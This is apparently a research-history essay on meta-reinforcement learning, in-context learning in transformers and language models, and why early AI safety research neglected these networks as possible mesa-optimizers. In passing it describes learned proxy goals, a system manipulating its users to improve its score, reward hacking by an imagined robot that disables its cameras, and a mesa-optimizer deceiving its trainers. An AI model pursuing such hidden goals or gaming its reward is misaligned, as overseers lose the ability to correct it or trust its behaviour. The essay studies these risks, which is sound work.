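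A transformer can learn within its context even though it has no recurrent hidden state. Some thought it could not, because a learner has to carry forward what it has learned, but a hidden state contains no information that isn't already in the history. Since hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), and hₜ₋₁ depends in the same way on the step before, hₜ is a function of the inputs x₁ to xₜ. A large enough transformer that sees all those inputs can compute the same function. In a bandit, a recurrent network adds one to a count after each win, while a transformer can recount all the wins before each pull. A transformer whose context held only one token could not learn this way, and neither could a recurrent network whose hidden state was wiped after every step.

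The argument depends on the words "large enough". By the hundredth pull, a recurrent network has applied its function 100 times in a row, while a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. The difference doesn't matter much for counting wins, because a layer can add up many at once, but it matters more for a calculation where each step needs the previous step's result.

One participant offered a counterexample. Suppose a program has to choose a random password, publish a scrambled version of it, and reveal the password later. The scrambling is easy to do but practically impossible to undo. A recurrent network can keep the password in its hidden state, but a transformer that sees only the published text would have to undo the scrambling. The participant conceded that the problem disappears if the input includes the random numbers used to choose the password, because the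 transformer can recompute the password from them.

Another participant pointed out that training shapes what a recurrent network stores, whereas people wrote much of the text in GPT-3's context. This difference has shrunk since then, because developers now train language models to write notes that the models use later.

Experiments since 2020 support the view that a recurrent hidden state isn't essential. The transformer that Sasnauskas and colleagues trained on bandits came close to Thompson sampling when nobody altered its rewards. In Alchemy, the LSTM and the transformer failed in much the same way.

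People also objected that GPT-3 had learned arithmetic in training, and that the examples in its prompt only showed it which task to do. This may well be right, but recurrent networks also learn by recognising familiar tasks, as Younger and colleagues found in 2001. If improvement with frozen weights counts as learning in a recurrent network trained on bandit problems, it should count in a language model too.

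### What "mesa-optimization" means in a transformer

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, 2023) used the term "mesa-optimization" in a more technical sense. It studied small transformers trained to predict sequences generated by simple mathematical rules, and concluded that the trained layers were carrying out steps of an optimization method such as gradient descent, which reduced the error of a small model fitted to the context. Such sequences suit this method unusually well, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained on ordinary text does the same.

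The group also designed a layer that performs this kind of optimization by construction. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, made the layer fast enough to use in language models with up to a billion parameters. For each token, the layer computes a key k and a value v, both of which are lists of numbers. It then finds the linear map Φ that best predicts the values from the keys, by minimizing

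½ Σ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + a penalty for large entries in Φ,

where the sum runs over the tokens so far and older tokens can count for less. The layer applies this map to a third list, the query q, and passes on the result Φq.

Suppose each list contains only one number, the keys so far are 1 and 2, and their values are 2.2 and 3.9. Without the penalty, the best map is Φ = (1 × 2.2 + 2 × 3.9)/(1² + 2²) = 10/5 = 2. For a query of 3, the output is 6. The layer needs to store only the two running totals, 10 and 5, not the individual pairs.

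These totals play the same role as the wins and losses in a bandit. The answer is also what Bayesian inference would give if the noise and the prior over Φ were both normally distributed, with the penalty acting as the prior. The calculation can therefore be described as an optimization, an update of a belief, or a fixed rule applied to a tally. When the lists of numbers are long, finding Φq takes a lot of computation, so the layer uses an iterative solver that gets closer to the answer with each step. Von Oswald and colleagues trained with 30 steps per token, and found that an average of about nine was enough if the solver could stop once its error was small.

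This satisfies much of the 2019 definition, since the layer searches for the option that scores best on an explicit objective. But the researchers wrote the solver and chose the form of the objective. Training determines only the keys, values and queries, and therefore what the layer predicts and from what. Von Oswald and colleagues make the same distinction when they link their work to Hubinger's, saying that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers. MesaNet is therefore not evidence that optimizers arise unintentionally.

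It also gives no reason to worry about the layer's goals. The layer compares linear maps, not actions, and the best map is the one that most closely fits the text already in the context. That objective does not rank states of the world. A language model made of such layers could still come to pursue goals, but showing that would take evidence about the whole model's behaviour.

MesaNet helps with the question of recurrence because it is a recurrent network. Its running totals use the same amount of memory for any length of text. Von Oswald and colleagues compared it with a transformer of the same size trained on the same text. The two predicted about equally well on average, but MesaNet was better early in a text and the transformer later on. On tests of recalling details from the context, the transformer scored 52.3% and MesaNet 41.8%. A transformer can in principle recompute any hidden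 state from the history, but a hidden state of fixed size can't hold everything in a long history. In a bandit, four counts hold all the useful information. The small networks are therefore a better model of learning from evidence that a few numbers can summarise than of recalling particular details.

### Language models on bandits

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) nearly repeated the 2016 bandit experiments with language models. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits with 50 pulls, and tested them on runs of up to 300 pulls. Before each pull, the model received a short text listing how often it had pulled each arm and the average reward. It then wrote out its reasoning and named an arm. A recurrent network has to keep this tally in its hidden state, but here the text supplied it, so the model only had to learn how to use it to choose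 an arm.

One version of the model trained on the bandit's rewards, and another earned a reward whenever it made the same choice as UCB. The table shows results for the larger model on 64 bandits with normally distributed rewards. The last column gives the number of lifetimes in which the player never chose the best arm again after pull 50.

| Player | Average reward per pull | Lifetimes without the best arm after pull 50 |
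|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.79 | 0 |
| Model trained on bandit rewards | 1.01 | 1 |
| Model trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 5 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 2 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 0 |
| Greedy choice | 1.01 | 16 |

Training on rewards made the model as good as standard bandit algorithms, as it had with the networks of 2016. Imitation worked better than reward, as it had when Duan and colleagues trained a network to copy the Gittins method. The 3-billion-parameter model is a closer parallel, because it did not improve when Chen and colleagues rewarded it for the quality of each arm it chose, but it did learn from UCB's choices. Once again, the model could represent a good policy that the outer loop failed to find. This is the clearest case of a difficulty found in the small networks recurring in language models.

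Chen and colleagues also conclude that training makes the models too greedy, so they give up on good arms early. This test provides little evidence of that for the model trained on bandit rewards, which abandoned the best arm once in 64 lifetimes, compared with twice for UCB. The evidence is better for the model trained to match UCB, because its written reasoning suggests a cause. UCB gives each arm a bonus of c√(log t / T), where t is the total number of pulls and T is the number of pulls of that arm. In 98% of its explanations, the model used c√(log(T + 1) / T) instead. With c = 0.5, an arm that has been pulled only twice has a UCB bonus of 0.70 after 50 total pulls and 0.84 after 300, so UCB eventually tries it again. The model's bonus stays at 0.37 until the arm is pulled again, which may never happen.

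The written reasoning is also relevant to whether the model searches, because it shows the model giving each arm a score and picking the highest, which is a small, explicit comparison of options. Researchers have not found such a clear comparison in the bandit networks of 2016. But the model's training text probably included bandit formulas, and Chen and colleagues then rewarded the model for matching one, so this procedure did not arise from reward alone. The reasoning also doesn't fully explain the model's choices. The model often made arithmetic mistakes, and when it departed from its own formula, it chose the arm with the highest average more than 86% of the time.

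The small networks were less useful for predicting how widely the learned policy would apply. Wang and colleagues' networks did poorly when they moved between linked and independent arms. The language models handled lifetimes six times as long as in training, and did reasonably well when the rewards changed from normally distributed amounts to wins and losses, though those trained on rewards became less reliable. But the language models' tests were easier, because a list of averages looks much the same after 300 pulls as after 50, and the arms in Chen and colleagues' bandits were never linked in training.

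### Learning across several attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the central idea of RL² to a 4-billion-parameter language model. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each attempt at a task separately. They gave the model up to three attempts in a row, and credited its actions in the first with the reward from that attempt, plus 0.6 times the reward from the second and 0.36 times the reward from the third. A failed first attempt can therefore still earn credit if it turns up useful information.

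After each failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, which stayed in its context along with the record of the attempt. Training rewarded the reflection according to how well the next attempt went, so the model learned what to write down for later use, much as the outer loop of RL² shapes what a network keeps in its hidden state.

Jiang and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning the same number of attempts in each training update to make the comparison fair. Their method raised success rates by 11 percentage points on Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated online shop. It also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks. Scoring several attempts together produced a model that explored more and made better use of what it found, as expected from RL². *MAGE* (2026) extends the approach to games against other agents and reports higher win rates, even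 against opponents the model had not met in training.

Language models that improve over repeated attempts may not be learning from the rewards themselves. Kwon and colleagues found that a model improved nearly as much when its scores were reversed. A language model can also learn from an error message or from seeing a box stuck in a corner, whereas a bandit network's only feedback is its rewards.

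*Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on a text version of Alchemy without training them on it. Some models beat a memoryless strategy, which the agents of 2021 had barely matched. But most models did not improve from one round to the next until the researchers prompted them to summarise their observations at regular intervals. With the summaries, some could also relearn the rules after an unannounced change. Gemini 2.5 did best, and much stronger models have appeared since.

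The summaries added no new observations, because the models already had the whole history in their context. The 2021 agent had also collected the information it needed, but failed to use it until the researchers gave it a list of the rules that were still possible. In both cases, condensing the evidence helped, and a recurrent network has to do this itself to learn.

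## Why safety researchers rarely used these networks

Safety researchers made little use of recurrent meta-RL networks. In 2019 and 2020, DeepMind researchers published two papers on these networks that mention safety, and another group demonstrated a safety problem using a different kind of meta-learning. Nothing similar seems to have appeared between 2016 and 2018, when the original experiments were new.

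At least one person knew both meta-reinforcement learning and AI safety well. John Schulman was the second author of the RL² paper (Duan and colleagues). Five months before that paper, he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of safety problems for machine learning researchers to work on. But the RL² paper gave faster learning, not safety, as the reason for its experiments.

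### Safety-motivated work in 2019 and 2020

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), Ortega, Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why meta-training leads to Bayesian behaviour, and safety was a side issue. But they also argued that an agent can start to meta-learn when nobody has given it a family of tasks. They called this spontaneous meta-learning and warned that it could have undesirable results because designers can't easily control what the agent learns to learn.

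Suppose an agent with a finite number of internal states predicts an endless stream of observations from a single source. At least one internal state must keep recurring. Each time the agent returns to that state, it cannot distinguish this visit from earlier ones, much as if someone had reset its memory, but the source may be in a different state. In the paper's example, the agent is in the recurring state at steps 2, 4, 7 and 10. These visits divide the stream into stretches of two, three and three observations. Each stretch resembles a lifetime whose hidden task is the state of the source when the stretch began. Training the agent on a long enough piece of the stream therefore in effect trains it on many tasks.

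The argument shows that single-task training can include the elements of meta-learning, but not that it will produce a capable learner, let alone one that searches. It uses "meta-learning" broadly enough to cover very simple kinds of adaptation, as does Conjecture's later claim that one maze is a family of tasks.

Ortega and colleagues also suggested using meta-learning to make agents safer. Ordinary meta-training maximizes average reward, so it doesn't distinguish a learner that always gets a reward of 50 from one that gets 0 or 100 with equal probability. An outer loop that gave more weight to tasks on which the learner does badly could train a more cautious learner. They thought this would help an agent that had trained in an imperfect simulation and then had to explore the real world.

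Safety was more prominent in the 2020 study by Mikulik and colleagues, who tested whether trained networks and Bayesian agents could simulate each other. They hoped such tests would let researchers group agents that compute in equivalent ways, so that a finding about one agent would apply to its whole group, as a testbed requires. They acknowledge that it is difficult to find test inputs that cover enough of what a complex agent might experience. Two agents could match on every input tested and still differ in the unfamiliar situations that matter most for safety. In their own bandit experiments, the simulation also worked in only one direction.

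Four of the seven people who wrote the 2020 study had already published on safety. Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Pedro Ortega had helped write *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments. Vladimir Mikulik had co-written the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization, which described recurrent meta-RL as the closest research to producing mesa-optimizers. Even so, the 2020 study does not cite that paper. Its experiments test whether the networks are Bayes-optimal, but not whether they search or have goals of their own.

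### An outer loop that changes what a learner pursues

The third project began with a worry about systems that learn while people use them. In *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues pointed out that such a system can improve its score by changing its task instead of getting better at it. A notice for a University of Cambridge talk on this work (2019) gives the example of a program that predicts when someone will want coffee. The program learns that the person drinks coffee in the morning, then starts to wake them when they try to sleep in.

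In a longer version of the study, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" when a behaviour would improve a learner's performance but the learner acts as if that were not so. They tested whether adding an outer loop could expose such an incentive. In their simplest reinforcement learning test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs it 0.5 now and adds 1 to its reward on the next step:

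| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates receives a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects receives -0.5. But Krueger and colleagues wanted a short-sighted agent, which considers only its immediate reward. Such an agent should defect, because defecting increases its immediate reward by 0.5 whatever it did before.

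The learner was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it nearly always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, even though the rewards hadn't changed.

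One reason the learners cooperated is that an outer loop can take account of rewards over a longer period than the learner does. This doesn't explain why they sometimes cooperated even when the outer loop acted after every step. The outer loop compared learners by their reward on the latest step, when a steady cooperator gets 0 and a steady defector gets −0.5. It therefore copies the cooperator, even though the cooperator would have earned more on that step by defecting.

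A control experiment showed that this can happen without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It had mostly cooperated right after cooperating and defected right after defecting, so its estimates mixed together the effects of its current and previous actions. Meta-learning is therefore one of several ways to expose a hidden incentive.

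The team also simulated a news service in which showing users an article made them more interested in its topic. Adding the outer loop made the service better at predicting what users would click on, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. To remove the incentive, the researchers tried moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from its cooperation. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

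These experiments are only distantly related to RL². A learner consisting of one number has no memory in which a second learning algorithm could run, so it can't be a mesa-optimizer. The experiments do show that an outer loop can make a system pursue something its designers meant it to ignore. Krueger and colleagues could have tested whether a recurrent network would give up reward in one lifetime to gain more in the next, much as Hubinger proposed in 2019, but they chose a simpler kind of meta-learning for what they called an initial study.

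### What safety researchers studied from 2016 to 2018

Amodei and colleagues chose five problems that they considered "ready for experimentation today" and illustrated each with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because breaking vases doesn't lower its reward (a side effect), or switch off its cameras so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It might throw away something valuable because it can't constantly ask people what they want to keep (scalable oversight). It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or bring habits learned in an office to a factory, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

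Amodei and colleagues did not list learned optimizers, and their classification of accidents left no obvious place for them. In the first case, the designer chooses the wrong objective. In the second, the designer has the right objective but is unable to check it often in practice. In the third, the objective is correct and the system would behave well with perfect beliefs, but its data is poor or its model is too limited. The agent that learned to aim for red things instead of doors doesn't fit the third case, because it could know exactly where the blue door is and still walk past it to something red. Amodei and colleagues would probably have treated its mistake as a failure under distributional shift, which describes when the problem appears but not what causes it.

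Safety researchers discussed training on many tasks as a possible safety measure. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a system might learn a general penalty for side effects from one job and apply it to another.

Leike and colleagues turned a similar list into small environments for testing agents. They covered eight problems:

- safe interruption
- side effects
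- absent supervisors
- reward gaming
- safe exploration
- self-modification
- distributional shift
- adversaries

Each environment gives the agent a reward and also scores it on a performance function that the agent can't see. This lets researchers measure how far an agent's behaviour departs from what its designers wanted, but not whether the agent has a goal of its own.

In 2018, Ortega and Vishal Maini proposed a broader scheme, which *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) summarises. The scheme divides safety into specification (giving the system the right goal), robustness (keeping it safe when conditions change) and assurance (understanding and controlling it). Examining the inner learner of a bandit network would have fitted easily under assurance. Ortega and colleagues also cite a 2018 publication for the view that the unwanted results of spontaneous meta-learning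 are an open safety problem. Some people at DeepMind had apparently recognised the issue before publishing any experiments on it.

Much of the practical safety work at the time was about how people could tell a system what they wanted. Hubinger and colleagues cite four such papers from 2018. One trained agents on Atari games from human preferences and demonstrations, and another proposed learning a model of human judgements to use as the reward. The other two looked for ways to supervise systems on problems too hard for one person to judge, either by combining the work of weaker experts or by having two AI systems debate. Leike, Legg and Paul Christiano each co-wrote two of the four papers and Dario Amodei co-wrote three, so the people best placed to run safety experiments on RL² were busy working on how to specify the base objective.

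One of these papers, a proposal for learning a reward model, came close to the later idea of inner alignment. In it, Leike, Krueger and others described a "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward used to train an agent and the reward function that would best explain its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues say that a misaligned mesa-optimizer is one cause of this gap. So by 2018 practical researchers had a term for the gap, but not for this cause of it.

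### Optimization daemons before 2019

Writers on AI risk had meanwhile been discussing that cause under the name "optimization daemons". Besides the Arbital article, Hubinger and colleagues cite two essays by Christiano. In the first, from 2016, he discusses what the universal prior, a theoretical ideal for prediction, "actually looks like". In the second, from 2018, he asks whether minimal circuits, the smallest that can do a given job, are free of daemons. Hubinger and colleagues take their bottle cap example from a 2018 essay by Daniel Filan.

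These essays dealt with questions about definitions and idealised cases that a small trained network would not have settled. For instance, a bandit experiment can't show whether the smallest circuit for a task contains a daemon, because training doesn't find the smallest circuit.

The people who discussed daemons also overlapped with those who ran experiments. Christiano and Schulman wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four others. At the time, Christiano was writing about daemons, and Schulman was about to publish on networks that learn in their activations. No published work from those years seems to connect the two subjects.

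### Testing the explanations

Researchers had no precise definition of a learned optimizer until June 2019. This must be part of the explanation, because nobody can test whether a network is an optimizer without deciding what would count as one. But the general idea had been in print since about 2016, and the new definition did not lead to many experiments on these networks. The role of the missing definition is also inferred from dates, since none of the researchers involved seems to have given it as a reason.

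The researchers who held the idea mostly did theory, which is probably also why they rarely used these networks. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, the host introduced Hubinger as a former OpenAI intern who had worked on theoretical safety with Christiano. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, supported the 2019 paper, which contains no experiments of its own. This explanation is an inference, however, and Hubinger's September 2019 list of proposed experiments shows that he was interested in practical tests.

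The publications of 2016 to 2018 also show clearly that practical researchers were working on other things, but this doesn't explain why they chose to. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they wanted problems that were ready for experiments and relevant to current systems, and that arguing from extreme scenarios led to needless speculation. In 2016, a network with a hidden goal of its own would have looked like such a scenario. However, they don't mention daemons, so there is no direct evidence that they considered the idea and rejected it.

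Another reason, supported by direct testimony, is that the experiments seemed to add nothing to standard theory. One safety researcher in the 2020 debate did not plan to include the result in an alignment research newsletter, and said that basic reinforcement learning theory predicted it. Hubinger, who had thought about the link to mesa-optimization more than almost anyone, agreed that the result was neither new nor evidence about what happens inside the networks. This is good evidence of what two well-informed people thought in 2020, but weaker evidence of why others had chosen different projects three or four years earlier.

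Many others hadn't heard of the experiments. According to one participant, the post that started the debate became the highest-rated on its forum up to that time, although it described work that was two to four years old. One reader was astonished that a network could go on learning after its weights were frozen. The post's author had not realised that the 2019 paper cited these experiments, and said this would have been another reason to write about them. The connection was evidently not common knowledge even among people who followed the subject closely. Specialists were better informed, and Leike and Christiano, for instance, had both commented on earlier versions of the 2019 paper.

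Many people who would have found the experiments exciting had not heard of them, and those most familiar with them tended to find them unsurprising. This explanation fits the record better than any that treats safety researchers as a single group.

Weak tools for looking inside networks explain at most part of why safety researchers rarely used these ones. Mikulik and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had paid less attention to the internal workings of reinforcement learning agents than to those of recurrent networks for language or in neuroscience. Hubinger accepted in 2021 that people could say little about how networks work inside. But the tools were improving, and bandit networks are unusually easy to study. Younger and colleagues had found a readable code in their networks' memory cells in 2001, and Wang and colleagues reported in 2018 what individual units responded to. Some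 useful experiments, such as giving a network false rewards, require no access to its internals. Better tools would have helped to settle what the networks compute, but researchers could have started without them.

The most alarming failures also seemed to require much more capable systems. A mesa-optimizer would need to discover that it is in training before it could deceive anyone, and Hubinger and colleagues say that two of the ways it might do so would require such systems. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had similarly suggested that one reason so few people had studied reward hacking was that an agent may have to be quite sophisticated to do it dangerously. Their explanation dates from the same period as these networks, though it concerns a different problem. It applies well to deception but poorly to learned proxies, which can occur in very simple agents.

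### A missed opportunity or a reasonable choice?

Safety researchers arguably missed an opportunity, because a useful experiment would have taken little work. In the mazes that Duan and colleagues used, the target was always red. Researchers could have taken an already trained agent and tested it, with no further training, in new mazes that contained a blue target and some other red object. If the agent had explored the maze, found the red object and gone straight back to it on the second attempt, it would have shown competent learning directed at the wrong goal, years before Hubinger and colleagues described that possibility using an example with red doors.

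Early experiments might also have improved the definition of an optimizer. Participants in the 2020 debate repeatedly asked whether a network that tallies its wins and picks an arm is searching. Anyone who had tried to classify a bandit network in 2017 would have immediately faced the same question. The 2019 paper defined an optimizer by internal search before anyone had tried to apply that definition to the networks it mentioned.

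The delay continued after the terms had been introduced. Guez and colleagues published their Sokoban agents in 2019, but researchers did not find plans inside them until 2024 and 2025. A retrospective essay from Conjecture in 2023 called RL² relevant to safety and listed interpreting such agents as work still to be done. The essay cites large DeepMind agents that adapt quickly to new tasks and run experiments as a reason to expect dangerous abilities from the same kind of training, but it does not discuss why safety researchers had done so little with the small networks.

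The maze experiment doesn't depend on recurrent meta-RL. An ordinary agent with no inner learner can also learn to seek a door's colour instead of the door, and is easier to train. The bandit networks needed the least compute and were the most reliable of the 2016 systems, but their tasks offered little opportunity to learn a wrong goal, because the networks received the true reward after every pull. They were also poor places to look for search, because simple formulas do nearly as well as search on bandit tasks. Studying these networks in 2017 might only have explained how a small network counts pulls and rewards.

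The main alternative, learning from human feedback, became a standard part of training language models and addressed a problem that every developer of these models faces. In 2017, researchers had good reason to prefer it to recurrent meta-reinforcement learning, even without knowing how well it would work.

Safety researchers' limited use of these networks is harder to defend after September 2019. By then, the 2019 paper had called them the closest thing to a mesa-optimizer, and Hubinger had described experiments that a small team could run on agents of this kind. Mikulik and colleagues soon showed that the networks were practical to train and compare. Yet nobody seems to have tried Hubinger's reward test on an RL² network, even in a maze, where the result would have been informative.
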